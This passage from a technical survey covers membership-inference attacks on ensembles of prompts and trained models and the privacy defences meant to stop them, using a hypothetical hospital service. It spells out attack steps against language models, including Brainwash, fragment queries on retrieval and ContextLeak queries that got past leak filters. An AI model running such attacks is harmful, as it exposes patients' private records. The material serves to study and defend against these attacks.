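The first step uses some of the budget on every question, even those that go unanswered. The method also replaces Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces large values less often. At a margin of 40 votes and a scale of 10, Gaussian noise produces the wrong winner 0.23 percent of the time, compared with 2.7 percent for Laplace noise.

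On photographs of house numbers, the original method answered 1,000 questions at a total ε of 8.19. With these changes, it answered 3,098 at 4.96, and a model trained on the new answers was slightly more accurate.

### How the cost adds up over questions

The simplest way to bound the total privacy loss is to add up the epsilons of all the answers, and Steinke shows that this can't be improved in the worst case. However, in his example the worst case occurs only if the noise in all *k* answers falls on the same side of zero, which has probability $2^{-k}$. If the operator accepts a small δ to cover such rare events, the total grows more slowly.

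The next table applies Papernot and colleagues' bounds to noise of scale 10. All rows but the first allow δ = 0.00001.

| Total ε after | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition, any votes | 20 | 200 |
| Worst case with δ, any votes | 11.8 | 51.5 |
| 50 copies, every vote 45–5 | 3.3 | 17 |
| 250 copies, every vote 225–25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Fifty copies can't support a busy service at this noise level, even if they nearly always agree. With 250 copies, the vote margins are so wide that a thousand answers cause little more privacy loss than a hundred. The totals in the lower two rows apply to one particular pattern of votes, so the hospital couldn't promise them in advance.

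In Papernot and colleagues' own experiments, the votes were less uniform and the reductions were smaller. With noise of scale 20, data-dependent accounting reduced the total for 100 answers about handwritten digits from a worst case of 5.8 to 2.04. For 1,000 answers about house numbers, it reduced the total from about 26 to 8.19.

An operator who wants a fixed guarantee can divide the privacy budget in advance. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) describes a scheme that divides ε equally among a set number of questions. If the hospital allowed a total ε of 1 for 1,000 questions, and the privacy losses simply added up, each question would get 0.001. The Laplace noise would then need a scale of 2,000 votes, far more than the 50 votes the ensemble casts. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) notes that some services therefore limit how many predictions each user can request.

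Written replies use up the privacy budget especially fast because, if the copies vote on every token, a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 votes. Each chosen token also becomes part of the text the copies see when they next vote, so the privacy accounting has to cover votes that depend on earlier results. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) instead sets the amount of noise by how much information the votes carry about the private data, so a token that every copy votes for needs no noise.

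#### Many questions about one record

An attacker can also undo the dilution from plain averaging by asking many questions. If Ana's note shifts each average by 0.28 standard deviations and the variation is independent each time, *m* averages together give a signal of $0.28\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations. With fifty questions, the signal is about two standard deviations, the same as from one question to a single model. The questions would need to be different so that the variation among the copies is new each time.

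A noisy vote has fresh noise each time, even when the question is the same, so an attacker can repeat whichever question reveals the most. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this helps against PATE and similar methods, using 200 or 250 component models. An attacker who could choose a question and repeat it learned far more than one limited to ordinary questions. Against PATE on images, the attacker limited to ordinary questions learned almost nothing, even after planting a mislabelled record in the training data. This was partly because the component models agreed on most ordinary questions, and partly because one record rarely changed a vote on many of them. Reusing the first answer whenever a question recurs would block exact repeats, but an attacker could get around this by slightly rewording the question.

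#### Training a public model on the answers

The privacy budget stops shrinking when the operator stops querying the private ensemble. In the full version of PATE, the ensemble labels a limited set of public examples, and the operator trains a new model, the "student", on those labels. Users interact only with the student. Its only information about the private records comes from the ensemble's noisy answers, so the privacy loss stays the same however many questions people ask, and even if someone obtains the student's weights.

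Papernot and colleagues tried this on hospital records of patients with diabetes, predicting whether a patient would return within 30 days of discharge. They trained 250 component models and used 500 noisy labels to train a student that was 93.9 percent accurate at ε = 1.44, compared with 93.8 percent for a model trained without privacy protection. Predicting one of two outcomes is much easier than choosing each word of a reply from tens of thousands of options.

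### What agreement cannot hide

All these guarantees depend on each record influencing only one vote. If a record influences *k* votes, the noisy vote's ε is *k* times as large. Ana's protection as a person weakens in the same way if her notes, or near-duplicates of one note, are in different sets. Putting all of a patient's notes in the same set avoids this for the hospital's own records, but not for facts about the patient that appear in other patients' notes.

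Some variants deliberately train several component models on the same record. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a version of PATE that trains more component models on the data of people who accept weaker privacy protection.

Noisy voting gives practically no protection to a fact that every component model has. With 50 copies and noise of scale 10, ε for such a fact could be 10 per answer, which allows the fact to change an answer's probability by a factor of about 22,000. The models usually all share the operator's system prompt. Suppose the hospital's prompt tells all 50 copies to prefer prednisone because of a supply contract. On a typical question, the instruction changes the vote from 30–20 for methotrexate to 48–2 for prednisone. Prednisone then wins the noisy vote 98 percent of the time, up from 28 percent without the instruction. An attacker who knew these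 rates, started at even odds, and saw prednisone win on ten such questions could put the odds that the instruction existed at more than 300,000 to 1.

Data-dependent accounting would assign very little privacy loss to those ten answers, because it measures how much one patient's record could have changed the outcome, and at 48 to 2 that is almost nothing. The answers with the lowest measured privacy loss can therefore reveal the most about what the copies have in common. PromptPATE, a version of PATE for prompts, has the same limit. As Chadha and colleagues describe it, each component prompt contains the same task description and its own private example. The noisy vote protects the examples but not the description.

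Copies of one pre-trained model also share everything they learned in pre-training. If each copy is then fine-tuned on a separate part of the hospital's records, the ensemble is split for those records, but it is still a shared-data ensemble for the web text that the base model memorized.

The guarantee doesn't cover the person a question is about, either. Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, repeatedly asked a simulated PATE ensemble of 250 models the same question and used the frequency of each answer to reconstruct the hidden vote counts. Within the usual privacy budgets, they miscounted on average 11 percent of the votes on handwritten digits and 5 percent on house numbers. More noise generally made the reconstruction more accurate, because noise lets losing options win occasionally, at rates that depend on their vote counts. Without noise,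 the same option wins every time, so the attacker learns nothing about the rest of the vote.

Vote counts can reveal sensitive information because models tend to disagree about people who are rare in the training data. Wang and colleagues trained an ensemble to predict income from census records with the education details removed. They guessed that a person had a PhD whenever fewer than 75 percent of the models agreed. On a test group with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs, 75 percent of the people they flagged had one. This didn't violate differential privacy, because the people tested weren't in the training data. Similarly, someone with part of a patient's file could submit it to the hospital's service and learn more about the patient from how evenly the copies' votes split.

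Hiding whether a record was present does not necessarily keep its text out of the replies. If the copies would produce a sentence even without a given record, differential privacy allows them to release it. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found something similar under their own privacy measure. Their ensemble still printed a memorized canary just as often when membership inference on it was no better than guessing.

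## Experiments on ensembles of prompts

When an operator splits private examples among several prompts and combines the answers, membership attacks become much less successful. In some tests, the attacks did little better than guessing. But most of these tests used small models and attackers who barely adjusted their methods to the defence.

In this section the hospital again puts patient records in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and the attacker still has a copy of Ana's note.

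### Attacks on four examples in a prompt

In *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) ran the first membership attack on examples in a prompt and tested an ensemble against it. (The Duan and colleagues who tested attacks on the Pile are a different team.) They used GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, to classify texts, such as film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt contained four private examples with their correct labels.

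The attack needs one query per text and no reference model. The attacker submits a text, reads the probability of its correct label, and classifies the text as a member if that probability is high. This works because the model is more confident about a text that appears in the prompt with its label. If the hospital's prompt contained Ana's case with the label "refer", the model might give "refer" a probability of 0.97 when somebody submitted her case, compared with 0.80 if the prompt didn't contain it.

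The table shows the share of members that the attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

| Task | Examples in a prompt | Examples used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 22.2% | 0.1% |
| Film reviews | 13.7% | 0.2% |
| Whether one statement implies another | 27.2% | 5.1% |
| Types of question | 1.9% | 0.3% |

The figures for prompts are averages over 50 prompts. Individual prompts varied widely, because each had only four members to find.

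An attacker who screened the whole news collection would wrongly flag about ten texts for every one flagged correctly, because roughly 10,000 of the texts were not in any given prompt. The risk is greater when retrieval gives the attacker good reason to expect a particular record in the prompt.

Duan and colleagues conclude that prompting leaks more than fine-tuning, but they tested only a very light form of fine-tuning, which adjusted the model's last layer and a small added component that outputs the labels. Fine-tuning all the weights can expose far more. Ilić and colleagues' attack found nearly all the members in a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, while the attack on prompts found 43.3 percent of the news examples at that rate. The two attacks use different information, so this isn't a strict comparison, but the results are reason enough not to assume that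 fine-tuning is safer.

Leakage also depended on model size. On film reviews, a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters leaked more about its prompts than the large one did at similar accuracy. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise better, and so respond more similarly to members and non-members.

### Attacks that read only the reply

An operator can block this attack by returning labels without probabilities. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that other attacks need only the text the model generates. The simplest check whether the model labels a given text correctly, or ask the model whether it has seen the text before. Another, called Repeat, supplies the text's first three words and measures how closely the model's continuation resembles the rest.

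The Brainwash attack works even if the service returns only a label. The attacker puts copies of the text with a wrong label in front of the question, adding more until the model gives the wrong label too. This usually takes more copies when the prompt already contains the text with its correct label. With one example in the prompt and equal numbers of members and non-members, Brainwash was right more than 97 percent of the time against LLaMA, an early Meta model, on two of three datasets. Adding examples to the prompt made Repeat and Brainwash less accurate, and examples in the middle were often harder to detect than those at either end.

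Wen and colleagues tested three defences, none of which was an ensemble: an instruction not to mention the examples, a second model that rewrote each reply, and synthetic examples generated with differential privacy. Each helped against only some attacks. Rewriting disrupts Repeat, for example, but can't hide a label. Together, the defences reduced the accuracy of an attack combining Repeat and Brainwash from about 80 percent to 56 percent, where guessing would score 50. However, the synthetic examples were close to gibberish, so they may have been of little use for the task.

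### Fifty prompts with different examples

Duan and colleagues used a split ensemble as their defence. They generated 1,000 prompts, kept 50 of the most accurate ones that shared no examples, and sent every question to all 50. They then tried two ways of combining the answers.

With averaging, the service returns the mean probability of each label, and the attacker uses the one for the correct label, exactly as before.

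With voting, the attacker in this test saw the share of votes that went to the correct label, such as 45 out of 50, and not just the winning label. A service that returned only the winning label would reveal less, so the test was fairly demanding in this respect.

For both rules and all four tasks, the attack did little better than guessing. With averaging, 16 prompts were enough to bring the mean AUC below 0.55 on every task. The theory of averaging predicts similar values on film reviews, where the attack on single prompts had an AUC of 0.72. It predicts about 0.56 for 16 prompts that vary independently and 0.53 for 50. These values would be even lower if the prompts tended to err on the same texts.

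The ensembles were also more accurate than a typical single prompt:

| Task | Average single prompt | Averaging | Voting | Best single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 73.4% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 83% |
| Film reviews | 85.4% | 90.4% | 90.8% | 88% |
| Whether one statement implies another | 62.5% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 73% |
| Types of question | 40.6% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 59% |

The last column makes the gain less impressive, because an operator who used only the best of the 50 prompts might have done about as well on three of the tasks as one who combined them all. The figures in that column are somewhat inflated, since they come from the validation data that the researchers used to choose the prompts. Using only the best prompt would also give its four examples no protection, so Duan and colleagues ruled it out. They ruled out a weighted average for the same reason, since earlier work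 had found that nearly all the weight ends up on one prompt.

The paper states that the method provides no formal guarantee. It tabulates true-positive rates at low false-positive rates for the single prompts but not for the ensembles. A few of the 200 examples could still have been easy to identify even with an AUC near 0.5.

### Attacks on retrieved examples

The 50 prompts were fixed, but the hospital's service chooses records to suit each question. Kulkarni and colleagues studied a service of this kind. Each of its records contains a text, a question about the text and the answer. When a user submits a text and a question, the service adds the record with the most similar text to the prompt as a worked example.

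Their main attack reads only the service's answers, and uses questions about incomplete texts:

1. Submit the first word of the text together with the question, and note the answer.
2. Do the same with the first two words, the first three, and so on up to the full text.
3. Measure how similar each answer is to the true one, which the attacker knows.
4. Divide each similarity by the number of words submitted, and add up the results.

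If $P_i$ is the answer to the fragment of *i* words, *a* is the true answer and *f* measures similarity, the score is

$$\ell = \sum_i \frac{f(P_i, a)}{i}$$

A correct answer to a very short fragment is strong evidence of membership. The fragment doesn't contain the answer, so the answer must have come from the retrieved record. Dividing by the fragment's length gives these answers the most weight.

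Suppose Ana's note is 100 words long and names her drug at word 60. The attacker asks which drug she takes, and counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If her note is in the database, the service might retrieve it once the fragment reaches word 5 and answer correctly from then on, which gives a score of 3.1. If her note isn't there, the service can't answer until the fragment reaches word 60, and the score is 0.5. Without the division, the totals would be 96 and 41, a much smaller ratio.

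The tests covered three collections of questions, on Wikipedia articles, news stories, and a mixture that included online comments and product reviews. The models were a Gemma model from Google with two billion parameters and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion. When the attacker had the exact text, the AUC was between 0.87 and 0.89. When the attacker had a reworded copy, it was between 0.68 and 0.89, depending on the model and the collection. With the exact text, the attacker could submit only the shortest tenth of the fragments, which would be ten queries for Ana's note, and still reach about 0.85.

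The AUC on reworded texts fell to between 0.54 and 0.57 against a larger Gemma model with seven billion parameters when the attacker used every fragment. But another attack in the paper remained strong, with an AUC between 0.88 and 0.90 on the larger model. The attacker submits the beginning of a text, asks for just the next word, and uses a reference model to estimate how probable the true word was. An operator can hinder this attack by accepting the text and the question in separate fields, so that the model answers questions but never continues the text.

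To stop the attack that uses answers, Kulkarni and colleagues suggest checking whether a submitted text ends mid-sentence. The operator could also run each question through the model again without any retrieved record. If the second answer is that information is missing, the first probably came from a private record.

### Combining answers by their most frequent words

Averaging and voting suit tasks with a fixed list of labels. Free-form answers are harder to combine because two prompts can express the same answer in different words. Kulkarni and colleagues adapted the ensemble as follows:

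1. Retrieve the *m* records closest to the submitted text.
2. Write *m* prompts, each with a different one of these records, and collect *m* answers.
3. Find the words that occur most often in the answers.
4. Give these words to the model and ask it for a final answer, which goes to the user.

If the record the attacker is testing for is in the database, it appears in only one of the *m* prompts, which should dilute its influence. The researchers tested the defence against the attack that uses answers, under the conditions most favourable to the attacker: the exact text and every fragment. The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

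| Collection and model | One prompt | Two prompts | Five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Gemma | 38.9% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Wikipedia, Pythia | 45.1% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Mixed sources, Gemma | 39.3% | 7.4% | 9.2% |
| News, Gemma | 66.1% | 29.5% | 12.5% |

The table omits Pythia's results on the mixed sources and the news because the paper prints identical figures for both under the defence, probably through a copying error. In the four rows shown, using five prompts reduced the AUC from 0.87–0.89 to 0.52–0.57. Kulkarni and colleagues say true-positive rates fell by up to fivefold in most cases, though the rate for Pythia on Wikipedia fell more than eightfold.

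Using more prompts didn't always reduce leakage. On Wikipedia, five prompts leaked slightly more than two. On news, two prompts gave no protection at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, where the attack found 25.9 percent of members, compared with 24.1 percent without the defence. Small differences at that rate mean little, because the results seem to vary a lot by chance. On the same news questions without any defence, the attack found 17.5 percent of members with half of the fragments, 42.9 percent with four-fifths and 24.1 percent with all of them.

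Two prompts might plausibly be too few. If one answers "methotrexate" and the other "not stated", every word occurs once, and the drug's name may well be among those passed on. The model that writes the final answer could then be more likely to name the drug than to write "not stated". If one of five prompts gave the name and the rest answered "not stated", those two words would each occur four times, but the name could still be passed on if the service kept a long enough list.

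The experiment has two larger gaps. It didn't test the defence against asking for the next word, which was the stronger of the two attacks on the seven-billion-parameter model. It also didn't measure how good the final answers were. A defence that replied "not stated" to everything would defeat this attack completely, so the low attack scores don't show that the service remained useful.

### Attackers who adapt to the ensemble

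*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* gives good reason to distrust tests that use attacks that aren't adapted to the defence. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined five defences for image classifiers, adapted their attacks to each one where they could, and concentrated on the kinds of image most at risk. They measured about ten times as much leakage as standard tests had suggested, partly because standard tests average over all images. On undefended classifiers, an attack identified 4 percent of training images overall at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, but it detected the most exposed image 99.9 percent of the time.

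Neither test of a prompt ensemble went this far. Duan and colleagues' attacker applied the same kind of threshold to the ensemble's output as to a single prompt's. Kulkarni and colleagues apparently retrained the classifier that makes decisions from the scores, but kept the same queries and score.

An attacker who expects an ensemble could look for questions on which all the other prompts agree, so that a single dissenting vote is easy to see. Brainwash might work this way against a service that reveals vote shares. The attacker would add wrongly labelled copies until nearly all the prompts changed their answer, then check whether one still gave the right label. None of these experiments tested this attack.

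In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) did test an attacker who chooses questions this way. They put a canary, such as a string of 64 random characters, in one of 20 examples and divided the examples among ten prompts. The attacker asks the model to output one label if the canary is in its prompt and another if it isn't. If the attack works perfectly, the first label gets exactly one vote, from the prompt with the canary. The attacker sees the vote counts, not just the winner. The models were much larger than those in the other experiments and included Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

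When all the examples were in a single prompt, this method detected the canary essentially every time, even when the prompt included instructions to protect the examples or when GPT-5 screened the replies for leaks. Such filters check for private text, but here the reply is only a label.

Splitting the examples among more prompts reduced leakage in Choi and colleagues' experiments, even when they added no noise to the votes. This may be because prompts without the canary sometimes wrongly report it. If each does so 2 percent of the time, at least one of nine will do so in 17 percent of trials, and at least one of 49 in 63 percent, so a single vote for the canary is weak evidence that it was in the examples. A more reliable model would make fewer of these mistakes and therefore provide less protection. Deliberate noise, as in PATE, protects the examples without relying on the model's mistakes.

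If the service releases only the winning label, this query fails, and the attacker would need a question on which the vote is close.

### Near-duplicates in neighbouring prompts

Near-duplicates weaken any split ensemble, but retrieval makes the problem much worse because it selects the records most similar to the question. Fixed prompts with randomly chosen examples will rarely contain two notes about the same patient if the collection is large.

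If Ana has five notes in the database, the system could retrieve all five for a question about her case and put one in each of five prompts. All five answers would name her drug, and the most frequent words would include it. The ensemble would hide which note the answer came from, but not that the hospital holds her records. Kulkarni and colleagues' results don't cover this case, since they kept only one question for each text to remove duplicates.

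Aerni and colleagues measured a similar effect in SELENA, a defence for image classifiers that combines several models without adding noise. For each training image, it uses only the predictions of models that didn't train on that image. An attack on mislabelled images identified 13.8 percent of those in the training data at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. When the researchers paired each mislabelled image with a correctly labelled duplicate, which was in the training data half the time, the figure rose to 52.7 percent. Models that had trained on the mislabelled image gave its wrong label to the duplicate, and the defence passed that label on.

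As with other split ensembles, the hospital could reduce the problem by keeping each patient's notes together, here in only one prompt per question.

### Extra queries and lost context

An ensemble of 50 prompts requires 50 runs of the model for every question. Running them in parallel saves time but not computation. The design based on frequent words needs *m* + 1 runs for *m* prompts, or six runs for five prompts, and the last run can't start until the others have finished. The total computation stays small when the answers are labels, because each run produces only a word or so, but long answers require much more.

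Splitting also leaves each prompt with fewer examples. Choi and colleagues found that ensembles gave worse answers than ordinary prompting even without noise, which seems to contradict Duan and colleagues' report of higher accuracy. Much of the difference comes from the baselines. Duan and colleagues compared 50 prompts of four examples with one prompt of four, so the ensemble used 50 times as much private data. Choi and colleagues started with 20 examples and gave each of ten prompts only two.

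The second comparison is more relevant to the hospital. Its service now puts the four closest records in one prompt, so the model can combine information from them. If the service split the records among four prompts, the model could not connect a symptom in one record with a drug reaction in another when answering any single prompt.

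## Experiments on ensembles of trained models

Averaging or comparing the outputs of several models trained on the same private records tends to help a membership attack. Attacks usually get weaker when the answer comes from models that didn't train on the targeted record. Published results on ensembles seem to contradict each other mainly because researchers tested different arrangements.

Rezaei and colleagues (2021) found that averaging models trained on the same data made attacks stronger. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that using several models also strengthened attacks when the attacker could see each model's output separately. By contrast, *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) and *MIAShield* (Jarin and Eshete, 2022) reported ensembles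 that kept attacks fairly close to guessing. *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks* (Fu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reported large reductions in attack success for language models.

| Experiment | Component models that had a given private record | What the attacker sees | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | All | The average | Stronger |
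| Huang and colleagues | All | Every output | Stronger |
| Jarin and Eshete | One, which doesn't answer | The combined answer of the others | Close to guessing |
| Tang and colleagues | 15 of 25, none of which answers | A new model trained on the other ten models' answers | Much weaker |
| Fu and colleagues | One of two | A third model's rewritten answer | Mostly weaker |

### Averaging models that share their data

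Rezaei and colleagues studied image classifiers, which are far smaller than current language models. They used the most common kind of ensemble, averaging the probabilities from several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

One test used versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. Training stopped after 5, 45, 74 or 81 passes over the data, and the ensembles contained one, two, five or ten models. Adding models raised both accuracy and the success of the attack, especially when the models had trained for longer.

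Plain averaging never improved both accuracy and privacy. A single fully trained model was about 70 percent accurate. Averaging several such models increased accuracy but leaked more private information. Averaging models whose training stopped after five passes over the data leaked less than the single model but was slightly less accurate.

The main cause was that more of the models agree on the right answer for a member record than for a non-member. Suppose each model classifies 90 percent of member records and 70 percent of non-members correctly, and gives the right label a probability of 0.95 when it is correct and 0.05 when it is wrong. A single model outputs 0.95 for most records of both kinds, so one output is weak evidence of membership. The average over many models is 0.86 for a typical member record and 0.68 for a typical non-member, which makes the two much easier to tell apart.

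Rezaei and colleagues proposed a simple fix. The service still uses the average to choose the label, but it reports the confidence of the most confident model that chose that label. In the example, the reported confidence would be 0.95 for nearly every record. They report that attacks then often did little better than guessing, that accuracy was similar, and that the operator didn't need to retrain anything.

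However, the fix doesn't change the label, so an attacker who sees only labels learns as much as before. The fix also makes the reported confidence misleading, since a doctor could see "95 percent" when four of the hospital's ten models disagreed.

### Attackers who see every output

The hospital might also use its 10,000 notes to train separate models for separate tasks, such as assigning disease codes and predicting the length of a stay. An attacker with Ana's note could query all of them. Huang and colleagues measure such an attack by its advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. They prove that for the best possible attack on *k* models,

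$$\text{Adv}(k+1) \;\ge\; \text{Adv}(k)$$

Adding a model can never reduce the best attack's advantage, because the attacker can ignore the new model's output. The theorem doesn't guarantee an increase, but there was one in the experiments, where the AUC rose from 0.656 with three models to 0.706 with four, 0.743 with five and 0.782 with six.

Their attack, PRIME, works as follows:

1. Train several imitations of each target model on similar data, so that the attacker knows which records each imitation has seen.
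2. Submit a record to the imitations for every task, and summarise each output in a few numbers, such as its confidence and its error.
3. Join the numbers from all the tasks into one list, and train a classifier to tell members from non-members by these lists.
4. Submit the record under test to the real models, and give the resulting list to the classifier.

On three collections of face photographs, each used to train three models, the attack did clearly better than the best attack on any single model.

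| Collection | AUC of the best attack on one model | AUC of PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.649 | 0.732 |
| FairFace | 0.758 | 0.863 |
| UTKFace | 0.793 | 0.925 |

The only text experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on a collection of blog posts. Huang and colleagues report that their combined attack was 9.8 percent more accurate than the best attack on a single model. This figure is probably relative, since the 18.4 percent improvement they report on UTKFace was a rise from 73.4 to 86.9 percent, or 13.5 percentage points. If so, and if the best attack on a single text model was right 60 percent of the time, the combined attack was right about 66 percent of the time.

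The gain also depends on how much the models' leaks overlap. For *k* models that leak equally and whose leaks have a correlation of ρ with one another, the paper's measure of amplification becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With six models, this is 6 if the leaks are independent but 2.4 if ρ is 0.3. Shared variation limits the gain, as it does in an average.

The evidence for this part of the theory is weaker. On CelebA, Huang and colleagues paired a model that classifies gender with models for other features. Adding the model for large noses raised the AUC by 0.158, but adding the one for hats raised it by only 0.017. They attribute this gap to how differently the models represent the photographs. But in their main results, the nose model alone had an AUC of 0.649, compared with 0.521 for the gender model, so most of the increase could have come from the nose model leaking more.

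#### Why an aggregate is different

PRIME's attacker sees each model's output separately, and the theorem doesn't apply to an aggregate of those outputs. If the hospital averages the output of a copy that trained on Ana's note with that of a copy that didn't, the second copy weakens the signal from her note, but an attacker who sees both outputs separately still gets the full signal.

When all the models are trained on the same records, it matters much less whether an attacker sees each model's output or only the average. If the models' leaks are independent, the best attack on separate outputs adds up the evidence from each one. Averaging similar models has nearly the same effect, so both kinds of access help the attacker.

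Hiding the separate outputs is therefore essential mainly for a split ensemble.

### Secure computation hides the votes but not the answer

Sometimes the operator shouldn't see the separate outputs either, for example when competing hospitals own the component models. Secure computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing what each contributed. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can do this with secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that individually reveal nothing.

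In the earlier example of five component models, the model with Ana's note gave methotrexate 0.90 and the other four each gave it 0.05, for an average of 0.22. In this version, each model has a different owner. The 0.90 is 90 when written in hundredths.

1. The owner of the model with Ana's note picks two random numbers below 1,000, say 412 and 733. The third number is whatever makes the total 90 after discarding the thousands, which is 945, because 412 + 733 + 945 = 2,090.
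2. The owner sends each number to a different server. No server, and no pair of servers, can work out the 90.
3. The other owners split their outputs in the same way.
4. Each server adds up the numbers it received and announces only its total.
5. The three totals add up to 110 once the thousands are gone. Dividing by five gives an average of 0.22.

The doctor sees 0.22, the same average the hospital would have gotten by computing it openly. Without Ana's note, it would have been 0.05. Secure computation has hidden which model held information about her, but an attacker who reads the answer has the same evidence as before. *SIGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the protocols behind secure prediction services in general don't hide what their output reveals.

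Wagh and colleagues combined six language models, including GPT-4o, Grok-2 and DeepSeek, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The servers revealed only a weighted average of the models' log-probabilities. The ensemble answered 87.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 84.8 percent for GPT-4o, the best single model.

The system required at least five models so that nobody could reconstruct any single model's predictions. But GPT-4o, Grok-2 and DeepSeek had weights of 0.349, 0.303 and 0.347, which left almost no weight for the other three models. If the owners of two of these models shared their outputs and knew the weights, they could subtract their weighted outputs from the released average and closely estimate the third model's output. A minimum number of participants therefore guarantees little privacy unless each has a substantial weight.

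The user's question may need protection too. In *MIOPE*, Maat, Davies and colleagues (2025) encrypt the question in a form the models can compute on directly, and use secure computation to hide the individual outputs. Neither step limits what the user can infer from the final answer, so an operator may also need differential privacy. *PRICURE* (2021) combines it with secure computation because a client could mount a membership attack using ordinary queries.

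### Answering from models that didn't see the record

A defender can also try to leave out whichever component model was trained on the queried record. Jarin and Eshete's MIAShield does this with a split ensemble. A program checks whether each query matches a training record. If it does, the ensemble answers without the model trained on that record.

Finding the right model is the hard part, and they tested several methods:

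- leaving out the model that is most confident in the winning answer
- looking for an exact match between the query and a training record
- looking for an approximate match, which can also catch slightly altered images
- training a classifier to recognise which model's data the query came from

MIAShield could also run these checks in sequence, starting with exact matches. It reports that on three image collections, attacks did little better than guessing and accuracy fell by no more than 1 percent. It reduced the attacker's advantage by up to 30 percent compared with PATE. Compared with training with differential privacy, it reported better accuracy but no reduction in leakage.

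The operator also has to hide how many models took part. If the hospital had 50 models and published exact vote shares, anyone who saw a result of 44 out of 49 could tell that one model had been left out, and therefore that the submitted note was in the training data.

#### SELENA's overlapping training sets

Dividing the data leaves each model with less to learn from. Tang and colleagues' defence, SELENA, reduces this problem by letting the training sets overlap. Its main version trains 25 models and withholds each record from ten of them, chosen at random, so each model trains on about 60 percent of the data.

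If a query exactly matches a training record, the ensemble averages the outputs of the ten models that weren't trained on it. Otherwise, it picks a random training record and uses the ten models that weren't trained on that one. Tang and colleagues prove that an attacker who submits the exact record once can do no better than guess whether it was in the training data, because the models that answer weren't trained on it in either case.

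The proof doesn't cover two easy variations:

- **Changing the record slightly.** If the attacker alters one word of Ana's note, the exact match fails and the ensemble picks ten models at random. On average, six of them will have trained on her original note.
- **Asking twice.** A member record always gets the same ten models and so the same answer. A non-member gets a fresh random choice each time. With 10,000 training notes, the chance that the same note guides both choices is one in 10,000, so two identical answers would be strong evidence that Ana's note is a member.

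Storing earlier answers would stop only exact repeats, so SELENA adds a step called distillation. As in PATE, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, which here is the whole ensemble.

The ensemble answers each training record once, using only models that weren't trained on it. The operator trains a student model on those answers and can then delete the ensemble. Users query only the student, which gives the same answer each time a query is repeated and doesn't check whether the query matches a training record.

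Tang and colleagues tested the student on shopping records, hospital records and photographs. The best attacks were right 54.3, 55.1 and 58.3 percent of the time, respectively, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On undefended models, the attacks' advantage over guessing was three to four times as large. SELENA lowered the student's accuracy by at most 3.9 percent.

To adapt to the defence, some of these attackers used the half of the training data they knew to build their own version of the ensemble, then compared its answers with the student's. But the test results were averages over all records. Aerni and colleagues later attacked mislabelled images and found far more leakage, especially when a correctly labelled duplicate was also in the data. Tang and colleagues had acknowledged that their proof wouldn't extend to similar records with different labels.

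Both defences suit a classifier, where the query is the record itself, but they are harder to apply to the hospital's question-answering service. An attacker can ask about Ana without submitting anything that resembles her note, so the service may have nothing to match against it. If the service did leave out every model that had learned the relevant fact, doctors would be unable to get that fact from it too.

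### Whether distillation removes the signal

A student model can reveal private answers even if it never trains on them directly. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, September 2026) showed this for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own replies and the teacher supplies the probabilities the student should have given each token.

In these experiments, the teacher model received information that the student model didn't. For example, a hospital's student model might receive only Ana's symptoms, while the teacher also receives her confirmed diagnosis. The student trains on the teacher's probabilities and never receives the diagnosis itself. The attacker has both the symptoms and the diagnosis, and wants to know whether the hospital used Ana's case for training.

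Ordinary attacks found almost nothing. On one model trained on mathematics, the loss on the reference answer had an AUC of 0.516, and the average loss on the model's own replies had an AUC of 0.502. Lu and colleagues designed a more sensitive attack:

1. Train eight reference models on similar data that doesn't include the case.
2. Give the student the case and its reference answer, and sample eight replies.
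3. For each token of each reply, compare the student's log-probability with the highest given by any reference model.
4. Average the differences, but give much less weight to the negative ones.

For token *t*, the difference is

$$d_t = \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t) - \max_k \log p_{\text{reference } k}(y_t)$$

Only about 7 percent of the differences on the mathematics model were positive, but they contained most of the signal. If four tokens have differences of 0.6, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, for example, their plain average is zero. Counting the negative differences at a tenth of their size raises the average to 0.135, so they no longer cancel the evidence from the first token.

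This attack had a mean AUC of 0.875 across 15 student models trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming. The best existing attack on each model averaged 0.614, or 0.826 when Lu and colleagues applied it to the same sampled replies. Most of the improvement therefore came from examining what the student writes instead of how well it predicts the reference answer.

The main version of the attack needs token probabilities, the teacher model and knowledge of how the operator trained the student. Lu and colleagues also found some leakage when the attacker could read only text.

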